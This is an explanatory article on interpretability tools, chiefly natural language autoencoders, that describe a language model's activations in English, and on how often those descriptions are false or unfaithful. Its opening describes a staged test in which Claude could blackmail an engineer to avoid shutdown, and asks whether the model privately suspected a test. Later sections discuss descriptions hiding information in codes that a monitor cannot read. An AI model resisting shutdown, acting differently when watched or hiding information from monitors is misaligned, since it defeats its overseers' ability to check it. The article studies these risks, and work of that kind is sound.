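# Reliability of language-model explanations of neural activations

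## How language models are used to describe activations

Language-model explanations of neural activations are descriptions in ordinary English that one language model writes of another's internal state. The technique belongs to interpretability, the part of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they compute. The descriptions are appealing because anyone can read them, but they mix true statements with invented ones. Nobody has an independent record of the internal state to compare them with.

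AI developers already use such descriptions when they check models before release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a staged safety test in which Claude, the company's model, had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but the description of its internal state included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that sentence reflects something inside Claude, the test measured how Claude behaves when it suspects a test, but the describing model may have made the sentence up, in which case it is no evidence about Claude.

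### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. It predicts which token comes next, and to do so it passes the text through a stack of processing steps called layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the standard design. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, which begins as a fixed code for the token itself (its embedding). Each layer then adds two things to the list: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network (an MLP), which transforms what is already there. In symbols, with h for the list and ℓ for the layer:

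h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers that a model, called the target model, computes for one token at one layer. Attention moves information between positions, so the activation at a line break in a poem can encode a lot about the poem, even though the line break itself means almost nothing.

Researchers have no answer key for checking descriptions of activations. Training rewards the target for predicting the right next token but doesn't specify what its activations should represent. A bilingual reader can check a translation from French, but no one can read activations directly. Barez and colleagues point out that some of what a network represents may not even have a human name. Researchers do have the text that the target processed, but it is an imperfect reference. An activation discards much of the text and can hold conclusions that the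 text never states, which are usually what researchers want to find.

Older tools for interpreting activations produce more limited output than free text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled activations to predict one property, such as whether a review is positive. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a weighted sum of learned components, and a person or another model must then work out what each component represents. A verbalizer takes an activation as input and writes free text about it.

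### Reading an activation without training

The easiest verbalizer to obtain is the target model itself, unaltered. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) write a prompt that asks a chat model to summarise a passage but has placeholder tokens where the passage should be. While the model processes this prompt, they overwrite its internal state at the placeholders with the activation they want to read. The model then responds as if the activation were the passage to summarise. In one test on the open model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they used the method to identify from an activation which of two states an object in a text game was in. It was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, about as good as a probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

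*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalized this method so that a researcher can insert an activation from any layer into any prompt, at any layer, and even into a different model. One example reads the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The earliest readings are about Great Britain, later ones are about the Great Depression, and Alexander appears only after that. The readings thus let a researcher trace how the target resolves the phrase across its layers.

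But the model may also write words that do not come from the activation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", Chen and colleagues ask whether the activation held all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding a likely ending. To check, they score each word by taking its probability with the activation in place and subtracting its probability without the activation, given the same preceding words. A score near zero marks a word that the model would have written anyway. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information that the activation did not contain. In addition, the model was never trained to take inserted activations as input, and Barez and colleagues warn that this mismatch can distort or lose part of the information in the activation.

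### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

Training should fix the mismatch, but it needs examples with correct answers, and activations don't come with any. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) create the answers from instructions given to the target. They instruct the target, for example, to put "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" into its next reply, and record the activations. Another language model, which sees the instruction, writes a question about the assistant's manner and a matching answer. The verbalizer then learns to give that answer from the activation alone. The answer describes the instruction, so the method assumes that the activation carries the same information. The paper's abstract uses the term "pseudo-labeled" for the data.

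Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a user's questions about an activation. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. At the oracle's layer 1, the researchers add each activation v to the state h of its placeholder, after stretching or shrinking it to the same length:

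h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training data combine Pan and colleagues' planted instructions, yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets, and a task of predicting the few tokens before or after the activation. This prediction task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text and the amount of data has no practical limit.

Their most informative test uses models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracle still named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. This shows that an oracle can sometimes recover information that is absent from the text given to the target model.

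An oracle can also guess the answer from the question itself. When asked whether the target model thinks the user is a Russian speaker, for example, it can produce a plausible yes without drawing much on the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give this as one reason to prefer unprompted descriptions. They also object that the training data relies on planted answers, which exist only for the narrow range of situations in which a researcher already knows the answer.

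### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrow code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The two train together to make the reconstructed activation close to the original, so no one has to supply a correct description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and note that Chalnev had independently developed a closely related one.

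One step of training runs as follows.

1. The target model, which stays frozen throughout, processes a passage. The researchers take the activation h at one chosen layer, about two-thirds of the way up in most of the Claude experiments, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer is a copy of the target with a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with h, multiplied by a constant. In the open models the constant is large, perhaps because a strong signal passes through the early layers with little disturbance.
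3. The verbalizer writes its description one token at a time, with some randomness. The prompt asks for four or five short snippets, and the whole text stays under about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer that h came from. It processes the description inside a second fixed prompt. Its own activation at the last token, after multiplication by a learned matrix and the addition of a learned vector, is the rebuilt activation ĥ.
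5. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error, and both models adjust to make it smaller.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the learned adjustment in step 4 is necessary because a network's state just after processing a description differs from its state in the middle of the original passage. The adjustment moves the first state into the region of the second.

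The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is an average over many activations and many sampled descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor and the verbalizer learn from the reconstruction error in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the true activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because it affects the error through a choice of discrete words, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. It writes several descriptions of each activation, each description receives a higher reward the lower its reconstruction error, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely. Within each step, the reconstructor stays fixed while it scores the descriptions.

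The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. One of two additions that keep it readable is a penalty for drift, which Šekrst and Geld explain as a comparison between the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next word and those it had before reinforcement learning began. The penalty grows as the two diverge.

The method also uses a warm start, because a plain copy of the target model has not been trained on mid-layer activations in place of words and outputs nonsense when given one. In early runs without this stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw the text become unreadable while the reconstruction score rose. So they first cut passages off at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a short analysis of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor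 to produce the activation from the analysis.

Claude's instructions for these analyses are to give the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off inside the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude observes that the title needs completing, that the register is that of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should come next. These observations are sensible, but they all come from the passage, because Claude never had access to the activation. The verbalizer therefore first learns from an informed reader's guesses about what a model might compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure "inevitably introduces unknown biases". The style of the analyses, short paragraphs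 under topic headings, survives the rest of training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post by Lin and Chanin (2026) on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, the publicly released NLAs tend to write three paragraphs, the last of them about the token itself.

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

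Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructions' average error to the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. If the baseline's error is 0.50 and the reconstructions' average error is 0.15, then FVE = 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0.

After the warm start alone, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4, which in this example means an error of 0.30 to 0.35. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Smaller models reach similar scores; kitft reports 0.752 on the training data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the page for a publicly downloadable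 verbalizer. FVE measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences in a description are true. Judging a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it is called the round-trip check, and how much it can prove is disputed.

### Three levels of claim

A sentence in a description can be about three different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

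The lowest-level claims are about the text that the target processed, such as "The passage mentions a Korean king." Anyone with the passage can check them.

Claims at the next level are about what the activation contains. The claim that the target model represents a user as probably Irish may be true even if the passage never mentions Ireland. Such a claim is also harder to establish than it seems. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic describes a hypothetical target that represents several clues about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to guess demographics could combine the clues itself and report "Irish", even though the activation did not contain that conclusion.

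The highest level is what the activation does in the target model's computation. Barez and colleagues stress, in their discussion of probes, that an activation can contain information the model doesn't use, which may be left over from earlier processing. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. Šekrst and Geld cite a well-known case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model normally answers Austin, but when the researchers suppressed the internal component for Texas and replaced it with one for California, it answered Sacramento. This is evidence that the component played the role its label implied.

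A real description shows how the levels mix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line about a hunger "like a starving rabbit". They ran their verbalizer on the activation at the line break, which the model computed before it wrote the second line. The verbalizer wrote five snippets, which describe a comic poem with a punchline, a collection of playful verse, an amateur's request for help with rhymes, a familiar joke in which the animal turns out to be a rabbit, and the line break itself, with suggestions for how the verse might continue. The table sorts some of the claims.

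| Claim in the description | Level | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is light verse about someone grabbing a carrot | Text | True |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Text | False; there is no header |
| It contains the words "Wearing my white jacket" | Text | False |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | Text | False; the words are "grab it" |
| The next line will probably end in "rabbit" or "habit" | What the activation holds, if read as the target's own expectation | Plausible; the passage cannot settle it |
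| That expectation shapes the next line | What the activation does | Not in the description; the researchers inferred it |

The description in the fourth row is wrong about the passage, but the target did go on to write "rabbit". A sympathetic reader may therefore guess that the target was already planning the word and that the verbalizer wrongly reported it as part of the passage. That guess is reasonable, but the description alone cannot support it. A person who saw only the carrot and the words "grab it" might well think of a rabbit too, and so might a verbalizer that had picked up only those words.

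For the last row, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation at the line break. When they added enough of this difference, the target stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the procedure worked only about half the time. Something in that activation can therefore influence the rhyme, but this result is not evidence that the white jacket in the description is accurate.

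Three terms help distinguish such cases. A confabulation is a confident, specific claim that is false or has no basis in the activation. The white jacket is a clear example. The claim that Mount Everest is popular with tourists is true, but it could also be a confabulation if the verbalizer drew it from general knowledge rather than from the activation. Confabulations are common enough that Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes rather than relying on single claims.

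A claim is grounded if altering it makes the reconstruction worse, and faithful if it is true of what the activation holds or does. A claim can have either property without the other. The claim that the passage had a "Foolish poetry!" header is false, but it might be grounded if the reconstructor has learned to treat such headers as a sign of comic verse. A suspicion of being tested might take up so small a part of an activation that deleting it from the description barely changes the score. That claim would be faithful but count as ungrounded, even though it is possibly the one an auditor most needs.

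## What a successful reconstruction can and cannot prove

Before anyone trained an NLA, researchers graded explanations by how well a model could predict neural activity from them. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Each neuron is one unit in an MLP and produces a single number for each token. GPT-4 saw passages marked with the neuron's values and wrote a short label for whatever seemed to activate it. Then, given only the label and a passage, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's value at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks this method among the most successful approaches to automated interpretation.

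OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons. Most labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. According to the paper, even a high-scoring label might describe only a correlation, and so fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The score also doesn't measure what the neuron does to the rest of the network. In the paper's example, the label "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron was signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

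*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top-scoring 0.6 per cent of neurons, treating each label as a prediction of when its neuron would be active. Only 64 per cent of the predicted activity occurred, and the labels predicted only half of the activity that did occur. Interventions on the neurons produced no evidence that they played a causal role in how GPT-2 handled the concepts in their labels.

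Also in 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed an architecture much like the NLA, called a Consistency Lens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge as an independent forerunner. NLAs differ importantly from the neuron labels because an NLA's reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own descriptions, so it can give a word any meaning that helps it rebuild activations. Bills and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-4 to turn labels back into numbers, without training it on the labels, so a label had to work in its usual English sense.

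### What the score establishes

A high FVE, such as 0.70, on activations from outside the training data shows that the descriptions carry a good deal of information about the activations. If the descriptions were random and unrelated to the activations, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average activation every time, and FVE could not rise above 0.

A text can carry information about an activation without describing it accurately. For example, if the model that writes explanations consistently swapped two names, and the model that reconstructs activations learned to reverse the swap, the reconstruction could be accurate even though the explanation was false. In its public introduction to the method, Anthropic nevertheless counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, on the grounds that nobody can check the explanation's accuracy directly.

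### Swapping names without changing the score

Take an NLA whose descriptions often mention two Korean kings, Sejong and Jungjong, and always correctly. Let s be the operation that exchanges the two names wherever they occur in a text. Applying s twice restores the original text. Now build a second NLA from the first. Its verbalizer writes s(z) wherever the first verbalizer would have written z, and its reconstructor applies s to whatever it receives before doing what the first reconstructor did. With AR for the first reconstructor, the second NLA's rebuilt activation is

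AR(s(s(z))) = AR(z) = ĥ

which is exactly what the first NLA produced. The error is the same for every description of every activation, so the loss and the FVE are the same too. Yet the second NLA names the wrong king every time it mentions either of them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that consistently replacing each description with another text leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided that different descriptions get different replacements and the reconstructor reverses the substitution. The paper also shows that what a reader can learn from the descriptions depends on how closely the describing model's and reconstructor's use of words matches the reader's, and no reconstruction score measures that match.

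Denamganaï draws on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a speaker observes a situation and sends a signal, a listener acts on it, and both gain if the action fits the situation. One lamp could mean an attack by land and two an attack by sea, or the reverse, and the system would work equally well as long as both parties followed the same rule. A stranger who guesses the rule wrongly will prepare for the wrong attack. In NLA training, the verbalizer is the speaker and the reconstructor is the listener, while a person who later reads the descriptions is in the stranger's position.

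Only the warm start and the drift penalty tie the words to their usual meanings. The warm start uses English that Claude wrote about real passages, in which "Sejong" refers to Sejong. How strongly the penalty then preserves that usage depends on the probabilities the verbalizer assigns after the warm start. If it gives one name a probability of 98 per cent and another 1 per cent, swapping those probabilities incurs a penalty of about 4.4, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence before weighting. If the probabilities are 20 and 15 per cent, the penalty for swapping them is about 0.014, some 300 times smaller. The penalty therefore strongly discourages changes to words that had a high probability, but does very little to prevent swaps between names when none was clearly more probable. It would also preserve a mistake learned during the warm start.

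This argument shows that the score couldn't detect a name swap, not that trained NLAs make such swaps. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce one, since a swap doesn't improve the score and both models would have to change how they use the names together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the point about single claims, noting that the objective doesn't distinguish between versions of a claim that lead to the same reconstruction. Dingeto also found false wording that served as a private code in small synthetic experiments, so the possibility is a practical one.

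### A worked example

A false detail in an explanation may reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the variation among a model's activations has three unrelated parts, with 70 per cent due to the topic of the passage, 2 per cent to which king is under discussion, and 28 per cent to everything else. The verbalizer always gets the topic right and always names a king, and the reconstructor recovers none of the remaining 28 per cent.

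| Name in the description | What the reconstructor does with it | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| False | Ignores it | 0.70 |
| True | Reads it in the usual sense | 0.72 |
| Consistently swapped | Undoes the swap | 0.72 |
| False, with no pattern | Reads it in the usual sense | 0.68 |

In the last row, the reconstructor adds the wrong king's contribution to the rebuilt activation and still omits the right king's, which doubles the error on this part from 0.02 to 0.04. A false claim can therefore worsen the score, but only if the reconstructor relies on the claim and interprets its words in their usual sense.

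Regression trains the reconstructor to discount unreliable words, so it would soon rely less on bad names. If the verbalizer names the right king a quarter of the time and a random one otherwise, the reconstructor minimizes its error by adding only a quarter of the named king's contribution. It then recovers one sixteenth of the 2 per cent, for an FVE of about 0.701. A verbalizer that gets three names in four wrong would therefore score about the same as one that left names out. Keeping the names may even reduce the penalty for drift, since Claude's analyses are full of specific details.

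How much a fact contributes to the activation also has little to do with how much it matters to a reader. *NLA explanations can be shortened*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, trained several NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B with a small penalty on the verbalizer's reward for every token it wrote. One setting cut the descriptions by 28 per cent and left FVE almost unchanged. A penalty twice as large cut them by about 40 per cent and lowered FVE by only 0.015. The experiment could not determine how much of the reduction came from terser wording and how much from dropped content, so these figures don't show that a third of a typical description is useless. Under the highest penalty, the descriptions usually shrank to a few words that repeated the end of the input, or to its final token alone, which is very useful for rebuilding an activation but is something the researcher already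 knows.

### Unreadable codes and verbatim copies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two ways a verbalizer could score highly without being useful. It could write in a code that only the reconstructor can decode, which they call steganography, and the explanation may then tell a human reader nothing. Or it could copy out the passage the target model was processing, which they call input inversion. The copy would be readable and accurate, but the researcher already had the passage.

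Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the warm start has prevented codes so far, since it gives the verbalizer coherent English to start from. They also tested for codes directly by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling the bullet points or translating the text into French, then running the altered version through the reconstructor. If the information lay in odd word choices or in the order of the points, FVE should have dropped sharply. It dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow as training went on. FVE did fall substantially when they rewrote a description to make it coherent or summarised it in two or three sentences. But these changes remove contradictory claims and detail, so FVE would be expected to fall whether or not there was a code. They still think it likely that the text would degenerate into a code under enough training pressure.

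If reconstruction still works after a description is paraphrased or translated, that is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but much weaker evidence against a swap of names or concepts. A sentence about Sejong is still about Sejong when paraphrased or translated into French, so a reconstructor that had learned to treat Sejong as Jungjong could continue to do so. To find a swap, a researcher needs a reader who has not learned the substitutions shared by the describer and reconstructor, or a passage to compare with the description.

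*Why wouldn't the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating*, a short forum post, argues that the text that best accounts for an activation is the text that produced it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's lower layers, so the original passage should be an excellent input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see partial copying, with some descriptions quoting whole sentences from the passage. They give two reasons why copying does not dominate. First, descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they cannot hold a complete copy of the longer training passages. Second, with so little room, notes on the model's internal processing may help the reconstructor more than quotation would.

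The length limit prevents a verbalizer from copying a long passage in full, but it could still copy a short passage or the last few hundred tokens of a long one. The suggestion that limited room discourages copying is more doubtful. In the experiment with length penalties, the verbalizers with the least room quoted the end of the text. This is some evidence that tight limits favour copying, although the experiment used a small model under an extreme limit, and a verbalizer with 500 tokens may well behave differently.

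### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can use every word in its ordinary sense, reconstruct the activation well, and still fail to explain it. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that without explaining what the activation does.

They illustrate this with a two-part sentence of the kind a verbalizer might write. The first part describes the state as responding to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", which identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part is a claim about what the state is for, namely that the target has chosen to break bad news gently. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, a researcher could delete it without changing the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class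 would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt activation. A false account that moved it to roughly the same place would score about as well as the true one.

Their other example returns to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's intermediate step could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first gives a reader any idea how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovers only Texas from each, the two descriptions get the same score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealization, since a real activation at that point holds much more than Texas and a reconstructor would not rebuild it equally well from the two phrases. The example is also the weaker of the two, because the first description only hints at the computation and the second is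 incomplete but not false.

A description that allowed perfect reconstruction could still give a reader a false account of what the activation does. It would contain all the information about the activation's role, since the target model would behave exactly the same with the rebuilt activation in place of the original. But the reconstructor could recover that information even if the description's sentences didn't state it or were false. Present NLAs are in any case well short of perfect reconstruction.

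Denamganaï reaches a related conclusion from the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation. Training never tests whether the description supports a true account of that activation over a similar but false one, so it does not directly reward the verbalizer for including details that would rule out the false account. In Denamganaï's tests on two open models, descriptions helped a reader pick the right conversation from several, but helped far less in telling a true account of that conversation from a slightly altered one.

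### Do better scores bring better descriptions?

The main empirical reply is that descriptions do improve as FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around facts they could expect an activation to encode, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. A grader judged whether the descriptions revealed the known answer. For all three Claude models they studied, performance on the tests improved along with FVE over training.

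This is evidence against a wholesale swap of word meanings, because the grader read the descriptions as ordinary English, and an NLA that used the relevant words with private meanings would have done badly. The verbalizer also receives only the activation, not the conversation itself. If its descriptions reveal a user's occupation more often than guessing would, the activation must contain some information about it.

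The gains from training on reconstruction were sometimes small, however. On the classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 83 per cent after the warm start, and training on reconstruction raised this to only 86 per cent. FVE was also a poor guide for comparing NLAs across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet did best on four of the five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the target models differ too much for a clean comparison. Chalnev's independent version of the method gave less encouraging results. According to *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, its outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text, not good descriptions of the activation.

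These tests give good support to claims about the text, some support to claims about what the activation contains, and none to claims about what the activation does. For example, they can show that the activation retains clues to a user's occupation, but not that the target model had inferred the occupation from them, because the verbalizer might have made that inference itself.

Tests of this kind also have a built-in limit. The target computes the activation from the passage, and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the passage but cannot add any. Denamganaï uses this to prove that a description can carry no more information than the passage itself about any fact that the passage settles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. Researchers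 most want NLAs to support claims that the passage does not settle, and good results on these tests support those claims only by analogy.

### Does editing a description test its truth?

The other reply is that changing a word in a description sometimes changes what the target model does, as when "rabbit" was changed to "mouse" in the rhyming couplet example. Such cases do provide evidence about what an activation does. They also count against the possibility that the edited words had swapped meanings. The target was not trained with the NLA, so it could not have learned a private code from that training. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had used "mouse" to mean something else, the edit should not have produced rhymes about mice.

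Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect, but deny that this vindicates the reconstruction score. On their account, the new word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor moves the activation towards it. The researchers determined whether the state found there plays the role that the word suggests by watching what the target wrote, not by using the score. A misleading word that led to the same region would have scored just as well.

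A successful edit also does not show that the original description was true. Pushing an activation towards "mouse" could make the target model write about a mouse whether or not it had been planning to write about a rabbit. To support the claim about the rabbit, researchers need evidence about the original activation.

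## How often the descriptions are false, and how much they vary

Claims about the text are the easiest part of a description to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, which they ran on documents like those in a language model's training data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description, then judged whether the passage supported each claim and how specific the claim was. A claim that the text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty is about a theme, a claim that it mentions a man named Jungjong is about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a claim about a detail.

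The passages supported claims about themes far more often than claims about details. Researchers who later cited the result reported that 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details such as quotations and dates.

Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For one text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty and the most famous records of the kind. The text never mentions them. The target model may well have represented the annals, in which case the claim is wrong about the text but close to the truth about the activation. It is equally possible that the activation held only the general topic and the verbalizer added the best-known example. Comparing the description with the text can't distinguish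 these cases.

### Error rates in open models

The rates are worse for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judging model split each description into claims and label each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it or unsupported. The judge had to quote the relevant words when it labelled a claim supported or contradicted. It labelled 76 per cent of claims contradicted or unsupported for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and 93 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus, because the judge, the texts and the categories all differ.

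One example comes from a sentence about a singer: "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The verbalizer correctly reported that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, and then the full name as Tracy Ellzell.

Descriptions with this many errors can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a second judge only the description and ten possible continuations of the passage, and the judge picked the true one at least 96 per cent of the time. Knowing the topic may be enough to do this, so they also wrote questions that two similar passages answer differently, such as who lent a book to whom. Without a description, the judge could only guess between two answers. With the right description, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 60 to 67 per cent after the warm start and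 68 to 82 per cent late in training. The descriptions contain some information specific to the passage, but much less than the near-perfect scores on the first test suggest.

All these rates are for claims about the text. Lek and colleagues left out claims about the target's hidden computation and predictions of what comes next, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results do not cover claims about the model's thinking. There is little basis for applying the rates to claims about the target's thinking. Those claims began as imitations of Claude's guesses and could be more or less reliable than claims about the text. Checking the text more carefully would not show which.

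### Where the false claims come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training on reconstruction. This surprised them because deleting true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so one might expect training to remove the false ones. They concluded that reconstruction training probably does not directly encourage confabulation.

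Results on open models weaken that conclusion. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with the same recipe for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. In all three, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. FVE correlated with their defect index at between 0.78 and 0.96, although the index also counts writing faults such as repetition and self-contradiction. The results may differ from those on Claude because of model size or how each team counted errors, and nobody has run both measurements on the same NLA. Neither result suggests that more training on reconstruction will make the descriptions accurate.

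One proposed cause of these errors is that the verbalizer infers more than the activation contains, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list among the method's limitations. The errors fit this explanation well. If an activation encodes "a Korean official of the sixteenth century" but not which one, a verbalizer that has to produce a specific sentence will get the theme right and the name wrong. The singer's three names look like repeated guesses at a detail missing from the activation.

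Some details missing from the descriptions may still be in the activation. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90 per cent of the specific claims (names, numbers and quotations) had no support in the text. With an added reward for naming things that occur in the text, the share of named items that occurred there rose from 12 to 42 per cent over 800 more training steps. The verbalizer received only the activation, so part of this gain probably came from information it had previously left out. Part could also have come from choosing safer items, such as common numbers.

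The warm start is a second likely cause. Claude's instructions for the warm-start analyses invite it to include "specific - and relevant - textual examples", which Claude could copy from the passage. The verbalizer had to learn to write the same examples from an activation that may not contain them. If an activation leaves four kings equally likely, the verbalizer does best in this stage by giving each name a probability of a quarter, so when it picks one for a description, it is wrong three times in four. It doesn't learn to write "one of several kings" in this stage, because Claude could see the passage and never had to write that.

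The timing of the errors supports this account. In the retrained open models, the share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points during reconstruction training and ended near 80 per cent, so most of the problem was already present after the warm start. Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which NLAs with different warm starts had similar reconstruction scores but made claims that differed in plausibility.

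Later training can introduce recurring errors too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models trained with a secret word, like the Taboo models described earlier. The input was the difference between each test model's activations and those of the original model. With an existing NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, "leaf" appeared in about 5 per cent of descriptions for every test model, whatever its secret word. Further training on such differences removed this error and raised the rate of correct answers from 9 to 36 per cent. But "snow" then appeared in up to 12.6 per cent of descriptions for several models with other secret words. An investigator would need to know that rate before treating "snow" in one description as evidence.

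The third proposed cause is that the training objective doesn't penalize a false claim unless it harms reconstruction. The forum post's results suggest that false claims can help reconstruction. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in 400 descriptions with others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", lowered FVE by an average of 0.219, from about 0.41. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. On Anthropic's public NLAs, the corresponding drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

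If nine in ten of those specifics were false, the reconstructor was probably getting useful information from false names. For example, "Jungjong" indicates Korea, royalty and a period of history even if the passage is about a different king. However, the experiment replaced true and false specifics together, so the true ones may account for a good part of the drop. A cleaner test would replace only the false ones.

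These causes can operate together, but the evidence for the warm start's role is the strongest of the three.

### Differences between one description and the next

Descriptions also vary for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. A verbalizer could make the same mistake every time, or it could report a real property of the activation in only one description out of five. Sampling more descriptions would help with the rarely reported property but not with the repeated mistake.

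Some of the variation is deliberate. The verbalizer samples at temperature 1, picking each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two descriptions of one activation can differ. The result then depends on how several samples are combined. In a test on mathematics problems, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, took five descriptions of each activation and counted a success if any of them mentioned a plausible method of solution. If each description has a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). False claims accumulate in the same way. If a verbalizer names "leaf" in 5 per cent of its descriptions regardless of the input, the word will appear at least once in twenty descriptions 64 per cent of the time.

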